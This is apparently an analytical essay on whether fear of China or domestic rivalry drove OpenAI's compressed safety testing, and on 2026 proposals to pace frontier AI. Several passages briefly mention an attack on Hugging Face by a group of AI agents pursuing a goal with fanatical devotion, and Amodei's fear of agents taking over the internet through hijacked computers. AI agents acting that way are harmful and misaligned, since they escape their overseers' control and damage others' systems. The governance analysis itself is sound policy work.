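Some of the best-known evidence in the court records is about Altman's honesty. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in an October 2025 deposition about a memo he had written for board members, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying." Lines quotes that phrase right after the allegation about GPT-4o. But Sutskever wrote the memo before the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, so it cannot be about GPT-4o's launch the following May. The memo is relevant to whether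 Altman's explanations can be believed in general.

Lines also quotes Murati, who accused Altman of "creating chaos" and of telling different people opposite things. These accusations are also about how he treated colleagues. Murati would be an especially valuable witness on GPT-4o because she presumably knew why the date was fixed.

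## Whether the two explanations contradict each other

Two explanations contradict each other only if they are incompatible answers to the same question about the same decision. If an executive said that OpenAI chose May 13, 2024, as the launch date for GPT-4o mainly because of Chinese competitors, and a tester said it chose that date mainly because of Google, at least one of them would be wrong. Without the word "mainly", both could be right, because a decision can have several causes.

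Executives and testers have mostly answered different questions. Altman told senators how a future law would affect the country's position, while the testers explained why they had so little time with a particular model. No executive appears to have said publicly that China determined the launch date of GPT-4o or o3. Altman came closest when he promised to "pull up some releases" after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, but he didn't say which ones.

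Some accounts of launch dates do contradict each other, but the contradictions don't involve China. Kahn and colleagues traced the date for GPT-4o to Google's conference, while OpenAI said that only its internal processes decide its timing. The dispute over GPT-5.2 is similar. OpenAI didn't offer China as the real reason in either case.

Executives talk about China while testers talk about deadlines, and this difference has several possible explanations. Executives may be using China as a pretext. They may be right about what drives the company's strategy, while the testers are right about what set the deadline. Or the testers may not know what part China played.

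### China as a pretext

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of frontier AI, has made the fullest case that the real race is among American companies. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* for The Wire China.

Like Transformer, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the Chinese government isn't racing to build AGI. They see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and most of the government's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious state effort would require. American companies, by contrast, say they are trying to build AGI and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race "is being run between U.S. companies" and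 that these companies use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against stronger regulation.

Executives who say China is racing to build superintelligence may be wrong about Beijing's plans but sincere. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." But they think some of those actors probably believe it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. They compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had inside information, stood to gain from a policy of competition, and exaggerated foreign threats.

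Some evidence suggests that officials, at least, were sincere. Transformer cites Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials "came back to China." Officials speaking anonymously had less reason to posture, though they still expected reporters to use what they said. They may also have picked up the idea from the industry.

Rendall and colleagues also point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government fully committed to a race would presumably keep its best chips from its rival. However, officials who measure success by market share can be committed to a race and still favor selling chips to China. The sales are also weak evidence of what executives at OpenAI or Anthropic believe.

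Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mention that Chinese open-weight models have already changed American companies' decisions about open source, including OpenAI's. This complicates their own argument, because that influence doesn't depend on whether Beijing is pursuing AGI.

Agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be. Transformer's article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, and Rendall and colleagues repeatedly cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's work.

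### China for the strategy, a rival for the date

OpenAI's leaders could be building powerful AI quickly because they fear China, and still have chosen May 13 because Google's conference opened on May 14. Similarly, a politician may run for office to cut taxes and announce on a Tuesday because an opponent is announcing on Wednesday.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the view that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, even a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. This reasoning applies to companies as well as countries, so believing it can make a company fear both kinds of rival.

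Anthropic has applied this reasoning to both rival companies and China. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck which predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up." They also quote an essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail." It is natural to mention other companies to investors and China to policymakers, and doing so doesn't mean either argument is made up. Amadori and colleagues also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who accepts part of the reasoning and calls it "plausible" that a leader could at some point keep its advantage indefinitely.

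The weakness of this explanation is that it can fit almost any evidence, since its supporters can say that every remark about China concerns strategy and every remark about Google concerns timing. To make it convincing, they would need to show that China changed a specific strategic decision, such as how much to spend or how many models to release in a year. Such a decision could also shorten testing indirectly, because a safety team that has to test four models a year instead of two will have less time for each, whatever the reason for any one launch date. But no public document seems to show that OpenAI released models more often because of China.

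### What the testers could see

Safety testers rarely attend the meetings where executives discuss foreign competition, so China could have influenced a launch date without their knowing.

People who test the same model can truthfully give very different accounts of how long testing took. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers had access to successive versions of the model for almost four months, from early March to late June 2024. The employees who ran the catastrophic-risk evaluations described a process that lasted a single week.

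Reporters also influence which explanations reach the public, but their interest in conflict probably doesn't explain why China is missing from the accounts. Kahn and colleagues were writing about friction between OpenAI's safety and commercial teams, just after Mira Murati had announced her departure, and that subject leads to questions about who overruled whom. But a tester who had heard managers blame China for the deadline would also have given them a striking story.

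Altman provides a partial check, because he attends the strategy meetings. He spoke to the Senate about America's lead over China and posted about DeepSeek on X, but when he declared a "code red" inside OpenAI in late 2025, he was responding to Google. He could hardly have been unaware of Chinese competition, so the testers' limited view can't fully explain the difference. But the code red was only one episode, and it concerned ChatGPT's quality more than its safety.

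### Removing each cause from the GPT-4o launch

One way to compare two possible causes is to imagine removing each in turn and ask whether the decision would have changed.

OpenAI would very probably have kept its launch date even if no Chinese company had been building frontier models in the spring of 2024. Google would still have opened its conference on May 14, giving OpenAI the same reason to go first. On launch day, Fortune (2024) named Anthropic, Google and the Canadian company Cohere among the developers claiming to match or beat GPT-4 on some benchmarks. China did have strong models by then. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe Zhipu's GLM-4, from early 2024, as matching Western frontier performance. But R1, which led Altman to promise earlier releases, was still eight months away.

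If Kahn and colleagues are right, OpenAI would probably have launched later had Google scheduled its conference for June. The plaintiff in Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) repeats the Raine family's allegation that OpenAI had first planned a release later in 2024, in which case the delay might have been much longer. OpenAI's denial implies that it would have kept the same launch date.

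So the answer for Google depends on whom one believes, but no account of the launch gives a reason to think the date would have changed without China.

The test can mislead when a decision has more than one sufficient cause. If OpenAI had also promised investors a launch by mid-May, it would have kept the date without Google's conference, even though the conference was a real reason for it. The test also covers only the launch date. Without years of concern about China, OpenAI might have raised less money or grown more slowly, and might have had no GPT-4o to launch that spring.

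### How much one insider's account proves

The strength of a tester's account as evidence depends on what the tester would have said if the cause had been different. The figures in this example are invented.

Imagine 200 launches with compressed testing. In 100 of them the main cause was domestic, either the product calendar or an American rival, and in the other 100 it was China. Suppose testers cite a domestic cause in 80% of the launches where it was the main one. Suppose they also cite a domestic cause in 50% of the launches where the main cause was China, because they can see the deadline but not the discussion behind it.

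One tester per launch would then produce 80 correct accounts of a domestic cause and 50 mistaken ones, so about 62% would be correct. A single such account should therefore raise someone's confidence that the cause was domestic from 50% to only about 62%.

With the same figures, an account blaming China would be stronger evidence. If every tester names one cause or the other, 50 would blame China correctly and 20 mistakenly, so those accounts would be right about 71% of the time. Someone who attended the meeting where managers chose the date would be an even better witness. If that person cited a domestic cause 90% of the time when it was the main one and 20% of the time when it wasn't, one such account would raise the probability that the main cause was domestic to about 82%.

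Accounts from several testers can be strong evidence if the testers reached their views separately. Each domestic account multiplies the odds by 1.6, which is 80% divided by 50%. Three independent accounts would raise the odds to about four to one, a probability of 80%. But people who work on the same launch usually hear about the deadline from the same managers and discuss it with each other. If all three testers were repeating one manager's explanation, the second and third accounts would add almost nothing, and the probability would stay near 62%.

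Published accounts can overlap even more, as when the lawsuits reused the launch-party remark. In the Carrier complaint, Tech Justice Law also mistakenly cites a tester "involved in the process" as another witness to GPT-4o's testing. The tester called the shorter testing "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster," but was talking to the Financial Times about o3, almost a year after GPT-4o came out.

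Kahn and colleagues offer better corroboration. They write that the Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of their timeline, and that multiple sources independently confirmed it to them. But reporters at two publications can interview some of the same people, and readers can't check this when the sources are anonymous.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Internal records written before anyone complained would be more useful for deciding among the three explanations than more accounts from testers. Further accounts would help little, because the existing ones fit all three. The table shows what two kinds of record would probably contain under each explanation.

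| Explanation | Records of decisions on budgets and long-term plans | Messages about a launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Executives use China as a pretext | China makes no difference to the decisions | Managers discuss American rivals or the product calendar |
| China drives the strategy, and domestic causes set the date | Executives spend more or move faster because of China | Managers discuss American rivals or the product calendar |
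| China also affects dates, but testers can't see it | Executives spend more or move faster because of China | Managers discuss Chinese competitors as a reason for the date |

The records would have to show that executives would have chosen a different budget or date if they hadn't been considering China. A passing mention of China in a board paper wouldn't be enough, since executives may include one out of habit.

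Researchers could also compare planned launch dates before and after a competitor's announcement. If American companies often moved launches in response to each other, but rarely after a major Chinese release, that would be good evidence that domestic rivals influence timing more than Chinese ones do. Researchers would need the companies' earlier schedules, because outsiders usually see only the final date.

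The lawsuits over GPT-4o may produce some of this evidence, because the plaintiffs' lawyers can request internal messages and question executives under oath. Messages about the launch date are clearly relevant to those cases, but papers on long-term China strategy may not be. The lawsuits could therefore reveal why OpenAI chose May 13 without revealing whether its executives believe what they tell legislators about China.

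## The argument that testing mandates would help China win

Speakers in policy settings often reduce the case against testing mandates to one sentence: if America slows down, China wins. That skips several steps, and evidence against one step may leave the others intact. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. It matters greatly whether the United States or China leads in AI.
2. The American lead depends on companies releasing models quickly.
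3. A testing mandate would slow those releases by enough to matter.
4. The mandate would slow Chinese companies less, or not at all.
5. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm that testing prevents.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should oppose the mandate. The argument fails if one is false, but most of them are matters of degree, and a strong one can partly offset a weak one. Someone who expects a Chinese lead to be catastrophic may reject a law that delays each model by a week, while someone who thinks the lead mainly affects export sales might accept a delay of months.

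In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an event hosted by the conservative news site Breitbart that if China pulled away from the United States, "then nothing else would matter," according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Taken literally, this extreme view would rule out any precaution that caused any delay, as well as selling China advanced chips, which the administration has allowed under certain conditions.

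Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but doubts that a lead would be decisive. He asks which abilities the leader would be ahead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and engineering talent also affect a country's power. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became strong enough to outweigh all of those. This matters for the comparison of harms too, because a country that hurried to stay ahead could lose control of its own models.

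A testing mandate would plausibly slow Chinese companies less than American ones, since an American law would be hard to enforce against them. But Anthropic says some Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. They can't do that with a model that nobody outside its developer can use yet, so delaying an American release would also delay some Chinese progress, though not the Chinese companies' own research.

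### What insider accounts change

The people who described rushed launches at OpenAI gave evidence about two of the argument's premises: that the lead depends on fast releases, and that a mandate would slow releases enough to matter.

If Fortune's sources were right about GPT-4o, the rush let OpenAI present its model one day before Google's event. Which of two American companies announces first doesn't affect the US lead over China, so at least some of the speed that executives defend adds nothing to that lead. But these accounts cover a handful of launches at one company. Releases also bring in revenue and investment, which the company spends on training its next model, so repeated delays could eventually shrink the lead even if no single delay did.

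The insiders' accounts suggest that a testing mandate could delay releases a little or a lot. GPT-4o's testers had about a week because managers had fixed the release date, and if the law had required a month, managers could have planned for it. But some of o3's testers had less than a week, while GPT-4's had six months, and a law that restored six months would delay releases a great deal.

It also matters whether the delays add up. If a law adds three weeks of testing to every model and the company trains its next model during the testing, every release comes three weeks later, and the company's lead shrinks by three weeks in total. If the company can't start on the next model until testing ends, and it makes four models a year, it would lose 12 weeks every year. The actual delay is probably somewhere in between, since testing takes up some of the engineers and computing power that the next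 model needs.

A slow government agency could make things worse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He was urging governments to move faster, but opponents of a mandate can use the comparison to argue that such an institution should not be in charge of testing.

If the insiders are right, OpenAI's public account of how it times releases was at best incomplete, so listeners have reason to ask for evidence when an executive predicts that a law would be "disastrous."

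A tester's experience of having five days with a model is not evidence for or against the other three premises, which concern whether AI will decide wars, how Chinese companies would respond to an American law, and whether a biological attack would be worse than losing the lead.

### Whether domestic rivalry keeps America ahead

A defender of the race claim can accept everything the testers said and still argue that American speed keeps China behind. On this view, although OpenAI's managers were thinking about Google, competition between the two companies forces both to improve, which keeps the United States ahead whether or not either company intends it.

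This argument is the best reply to anyone who thinks the insider accounts refute the race claim, because it uses the same evidence. The more domestic rivals pressure each other to move fast, the more the country might lose from a law that reduced that pressure.

It has some support. After Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI moved staff and computing power to improving ChatGPT. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that when a safety-minded company like Anthropic tries to lead the industry, "being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and considers this a serious drawback because Anthropic's progress induces other companies to race toward superintelligence. Someone mainly worried about China could see this acceleration as a benefit.

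But a testing mandate would affect only some of what competition speeds up. Competition leads companies to do better research and build larger data centers, which can extend the American lead for years. It also leads them to test finished models less, which gets a model out only two weeks earlier. If every company had to test for the same minimum time, they could still compete on research, price and quality, and one of them would still launch first. Carmakers all have to meet the same safety standards, and they still compete fiercely.

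The reply is therefore much stronger against a law that limits research or training than against one that sets a minimum testing period. The idea that some of the lead comes from domestic rivalry remains a reasonable conjecture, since there seems to be no public estimate of how much does.

### Why a bad motive does not refute the argument

Suppose a company that makes smoke alarms publishes figures on deaths in homes without them. Its interest in selling alarms doesn't make the figures wrong, and anyone can check them against the fire service's records. But if the company's director says only that its alarms never fail, listeners have to rely on the director's word, and the director's interest in sales is a good reason to doubt it.

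The argument about China works the same way. An executive may make it purely to avoid regulation, and all five premises could still be true. Critics who uncover that motive have good reason not to take the executive's word, but they still have to find out how long testing takes and how far ahead the American companies are.

A speaker's motive is also a clue to what they have left out. Altman's 2025 testimony, for example, left out the difference between testing and government approval. A listener who remembers that OpenAI would have to obey the law is more likely to notice this.

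People on the other side face the same accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar charge about Amodei's proposal to let the federal government block frontier models that fail independent testing. It compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs. It also quotes Arnaud Bertrand, a French technologist, who summed up Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition."

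These critics may be right that the rules would help Anthropic. But a rule can help one company and also prevent disasters, so to make a case against the rules, they would need to show that the tests are useless or that cheaper ones would work as well.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the accusation with evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' honesty. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome. He adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. AI researchers may still overrate the importance of what they study, but a wish to protect Anthropic's sales can't explain all of their answers.

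A conflict of interest does matter when deciding who should be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous and is willing to suppose that his concern is genuine. Karpf still objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares. Even a sincere executive will find it hard to judge whether his own company's model is ready, which is a reason to bring in outside testers whatever one thinks of China.

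### A common rule for two American companies

A small example shows how a testing mandate could help the companies that have to obey it. Two similar American companies are about to launch new models and will share 10 points, which stand for revenue and users. If they launch together, each gets 5. If one launches first, it gets 7 and the other gets 3.

Each company can test its model fully or cut the testing short. A company that cuts testing short can launch before a rival that tests fully, but it loses 1 point on average through accidents, repairs and lost trust. If both cut testing short, they launch together and each loses 1 point on average.

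| | Company B tests fully | Company B cuts testing short |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A tests fully** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 3, B gets 6 |
| **Company A cuts testing short** | A gets 6, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B tests fully, A gets 6 points by cutting its testing short and 5 by testing fully. If B cuts its testing short, A gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by testing fully. So A does better by cutting its testing short whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both cut their testing short and get 4 each, although each would have got 5 if both had tested fully.

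Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies can't easily escape it by making promises, because whichever breaks its promise gets 6. A law that requires both to test fully gives each 5, so two selfish companies could both gain from a testing mandate.

A law that bound only one of them would leave that company with 3, which is worse than having no law. Anthropic gave much the same reason for weakening its safety framework.

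Making companies pay for the harm they cause could also work. If lawsuits meant that a company lost 3 points for short testing instead of 1, it would do better to test fully whatever its rival did. It would get 5 instead of 4 if its rival tested fully, and 3 instead of 2 if its rival didn't, so neither company would need an order to test. In his November essay, Amodei says that AI companies should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability isn't enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. One reason liability isn't enough is that a company can't pay out more than it is worth, however large the disaster.

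#### Adding a Chinese company

To add the race claim to the example, suppose a Chinese company that the law doesn't bind takes *s* of the 10 points when both American companies test fully, and none when they cut testing short. With full testing, the American companies share the remaining 10 − *s* points, so each gets 5 − *s*/2.

Without the law, each American company gets 4 points, so the law still helps them as long as 5 − *s*/2 is greater than 4, which means *s* is less than 2. If the Chinese company takes 1 point, each American company gets 4.5 and is better off with the law, but if it takes 3, each gets 3.5 and is worse off.

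A Chinese company would probably win some customers either way, so only the extra customers it wins because of the law should count against the law. If it would have 1 point without the law and 2 with it, the American companies together lose only 1 point to the delay and save 2 by testing properly.

These figures cover only what the companies gain and lose. The country might care more than the companies do about both the Chinese company's success and the accidents. Suppose the law gives the Chinese company 1 point, and this does another 4 points of damage to American security. The law now does the country 5 points of harm and prevents only 2, so it is a bad idea. But suppose each short test also does 4 points of harm to people outside the company. The law then prevents 10 points of harm, 5 for each company, and is worthwhile again.

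Two people could thus agree on how long testing takes and how many customers China would gain, but still disagree about the law because they weigh security and accidents differently. What testers saw at OpenAI doesn't determine how to weigh them.

#### *Racing to the Precipice*

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more formal model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a certain ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The chance of catastrophe is 1 minus the winner's level of safety.

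A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a catastrophe, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins safely. Enmity measures how much a team hates to lose. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for the team as a catastrophe.

When two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the other team can win by choosing a safety level slightly less than *s* − 0.2, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe, and so its expected payoff, is then about *s* − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − its enmity). It does better by undercutting the leader whenever *s* is greater than 0.2 divided by its enmity, so the leader can't be more careful than that without being undercut.

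With an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of catastrophe. With an enmity of 0.5 it can maintain 0.4, and with 0.2 or less it can be completely safe. A bigger lead also lets the leader be safer, which supports Amodei's case for export controls. But a lead over China doesn't help much if another American company is right behind.

The model also suggests that race claims can be dangerous even when sincere. The more each side believes the other's victory would be a disaster, the more risk both will accept. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams or letting teams know more about each other's abilities can also increase the danger.

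The model does not include a regulator, but one is easy to add. Suppose that enmity is 1, the lead is 0.2, and a law requires only the leader to adopt a safety level of 0.6. The rival will choose a level just under 0.4 and win. Opponents of the law would be right that it lets the rival win, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to about 60% because the rival no longer has to take such large risks to win. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the rival's victory would be.

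Both examples leave out a lot. Real companies compete again and again instead of once, and most unsafe launches cause no catastrophe.

### Why companies oppose rules that might help them

AI companies have opposed some common rules, which seems odd if such rules can leave both companies in the two-company example better off. OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 before asking the state to strengthen it, and objected to the independent reviews proposed in Massachusetts. The example suggests several reasons, and more than one may be true.

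The company may think that short testing is harmless. If it is, both companies get 5 without a rule, and any paperwork the rule requires leaves them worse off. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 only after the attack on Hugging Face. That timing is consistent with the accident having raised its estimate of the harm, although OpenAI also had public relations reasons to ask.

The rule itself may be too burdensome. Full testing is worth 1 extra point to each company, so a rule that takes away 2 points through staff time and delay leaves them worse off than before. OpenAI made this kind of complaint about the Massachusetts reviews.

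A company that is confident of launching first also has less to gain from a testing rule. If it would get 7 points even when both companies cut their testing short, it would have 6 after losing 1 to accidents. A rule that made both companies launch together would reduce that to 5. A company that welcomes rules when it is behind may therefore resist them once it is ahead, even if its views on safety haven't changed.

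Finally, the loudest opponents of testing mandates may be outside OpenAI and Google. Andreessen Horowitz, which funded the campaign against SB 1047, is an investor and has more reason to worry about the cost to startups than to want relief from a race between those two companies.

Fear of Chinese competition fits the pattern too, because a company that expects the rule to cost it more than 1 point to a Chinese company should oppose it even if it cares only about revenue. But such a company should be willing to support a rule that also binds Chinese developers, or one with a shorter testing period. Its response to those offers would be better evidence of its reasons than anything it says about democracy.

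### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

Something close to that offer came up in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, gives a later count of 1,324. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

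The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." They wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from someone outside the companies.

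The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Company A in the table is in the same position. The phrase doesn't identify the competitors, like the "competitive pressures" in the Financial Times article on o3. But the signatories asked for an international effort, which suggests they didn't think an agreement among American companies would be enough. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need to pace it" with White House officials.

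#### Amodei's September essay

Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a group of AI agents could pursue a goal with fanatical devotion. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

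He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. His proposal would let companies keep training models, but they would have to take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

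Amodei accepts that it matters who leads in AI, and wrote in his November essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." But he denies that slowing down would necessarily end America's lead. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." According to Mowshowitz, Amodei says in the November essay that there are other ways to hold China back, and that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also asked for legislation that would include testing and auditing.

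The essay is an exception to the usual contrast between executives and insiders. Amodei, a chief executive trying to influence policy, warned that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks worse. Testers at OpenAI, speaking mostly anonymously, had told reporters something similar.

His argument depends heavily on coordination, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had suggested. Amodei therefore asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

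A mandate would avoid this problem, at least for testing, because Congress would order each company to test its models and the companies would not have to agree with each other.

#### Altman and Musk

Altman replied in a post the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He promised that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right," according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026).

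These executives' agreement fits the two-company example, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma should refuse to slow down alone but welcome a slowdown that includes its rivals. They would not have agreed if they had believed that any slowdown would let China win, or if their only aim had been to avoid being slowed down.

Agreeing on X commits an executive to very little, however. Grech points out that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position in the days after Trump attacked it. In 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause, and he founded xAI the same year. Altman's promise on evaluators is better evidence than his general agreement, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps it. All three men were talking about the pace of the whole industry, so a company could support their position and still fight a particular testing bill.

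### The Trump administration's replies

Trump rejected the idea within days. On September 13, he told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins." He acknowledged that "we can put guardrails," but said "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen," as Stanciuc reported. The next day he called the premise of a slowdown a "sick conspiracy," according to Grech. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, a remark that CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* also reported.

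Trump's remarks cover two of the five premises. "Whoever wins with AI wins" is about the importance of the race, and "things that won't happen" is about the harm that precautions might prevent. He offered no evidence for the second claim, though the attack on Hugging Face had already happened. The charge of conspiracy is about motive, so it would not refute Amodei's argument even if it were true. Trump did not discuss how long a testing mandate would delay a release. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump and said his declaration about winning was right.

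*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy. Trump and the Chinese state media probably had different slowdowns in mind. A slowdown by American companies alone would help China, while a simultaneous slowdown by everyone would keep the leading country ahead, which suits the United States. Amodei's second step could be a slowdown by American companies alone and his third a simultaneous one, so the order in which governments took these steps would matter a great deal.

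The administration's actions were less absolute than Trump's words. That summer, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar abilities. Officials evidently did not believe that every delay helped China, and thought, as supporters of a testing mandate do, that some dangers justified a wait of several weeks. Unlike a mandate, however, these decisions were made case by case, with few published rules, so the companies could not plan for them.

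Like the executives, the government has commercial reasons to dislike a slowdown. Axios estimated in July that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a fall in share prices would hurt any president. This is a reason to check both groups' claims, but it doesn't refute them.

Bessent returned to the subject in October, criticizing "alarmism" about AI but conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said AI companies must take responsibility for their risks and that the United States would propose a system through which it and China would warn each other about AI incidents.

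Telling companies to own their risks could mean that they should pay for the harm they cause, which might make short testing expensive enough to change their behavior. It could also mean that the government will leave testing to them, which is the situation in which both companies cut their testing short and end up with 4 points.

The administration's main policy response was a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that signs can still gain by breaking the accord while its rivals comply. Frequent audits with public results reduce that temptation,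 because rivals learn of violations quickly and customers may object.

Amodei wrote in November that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline could give both governments some practice at sharing information about dangerous models, which they would need to do before either could trust the other to follow a common testing rule. It would not slow Chinese companies or make them test anything.

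## How much time testing takes and how large the American lead is

The United States could lose its lead under a testing mandate if the weeks of added testing were a large share of that lead, or if the delays accumulated from one model to the next. Both possibilities can be roughly checked, because researchers publish estimates of the lead and American developers held back several models in 2026.

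### Estimates of the lead

The most recent estimate of the lead in general ability is about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Kimi scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before he published on December 3.

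The same two models can put the American lead at anything from seven weeks to three months, depending on the dates used. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. It has grown by a day every day since, because Kimi's score does not change, and it will shrink when a better Chinese model comes out. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since October 23, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and counting from that date makes the gap 52 days.

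The size of the lead also depends on the index used. Willison reports that Artificial Analysis, the firm behind Raschka's data, scored Kimi at 55 on another scale in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, while Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53.

In cybersecurity, the lead looks longer. In October, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model on their cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

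This figure also includes time that passed after the Chinese model appeared. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), so the gap on that day was about four or five months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models by release date and puts two earlier Chinese models a similar four to seven months behind. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

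China shows less sign of catching up in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

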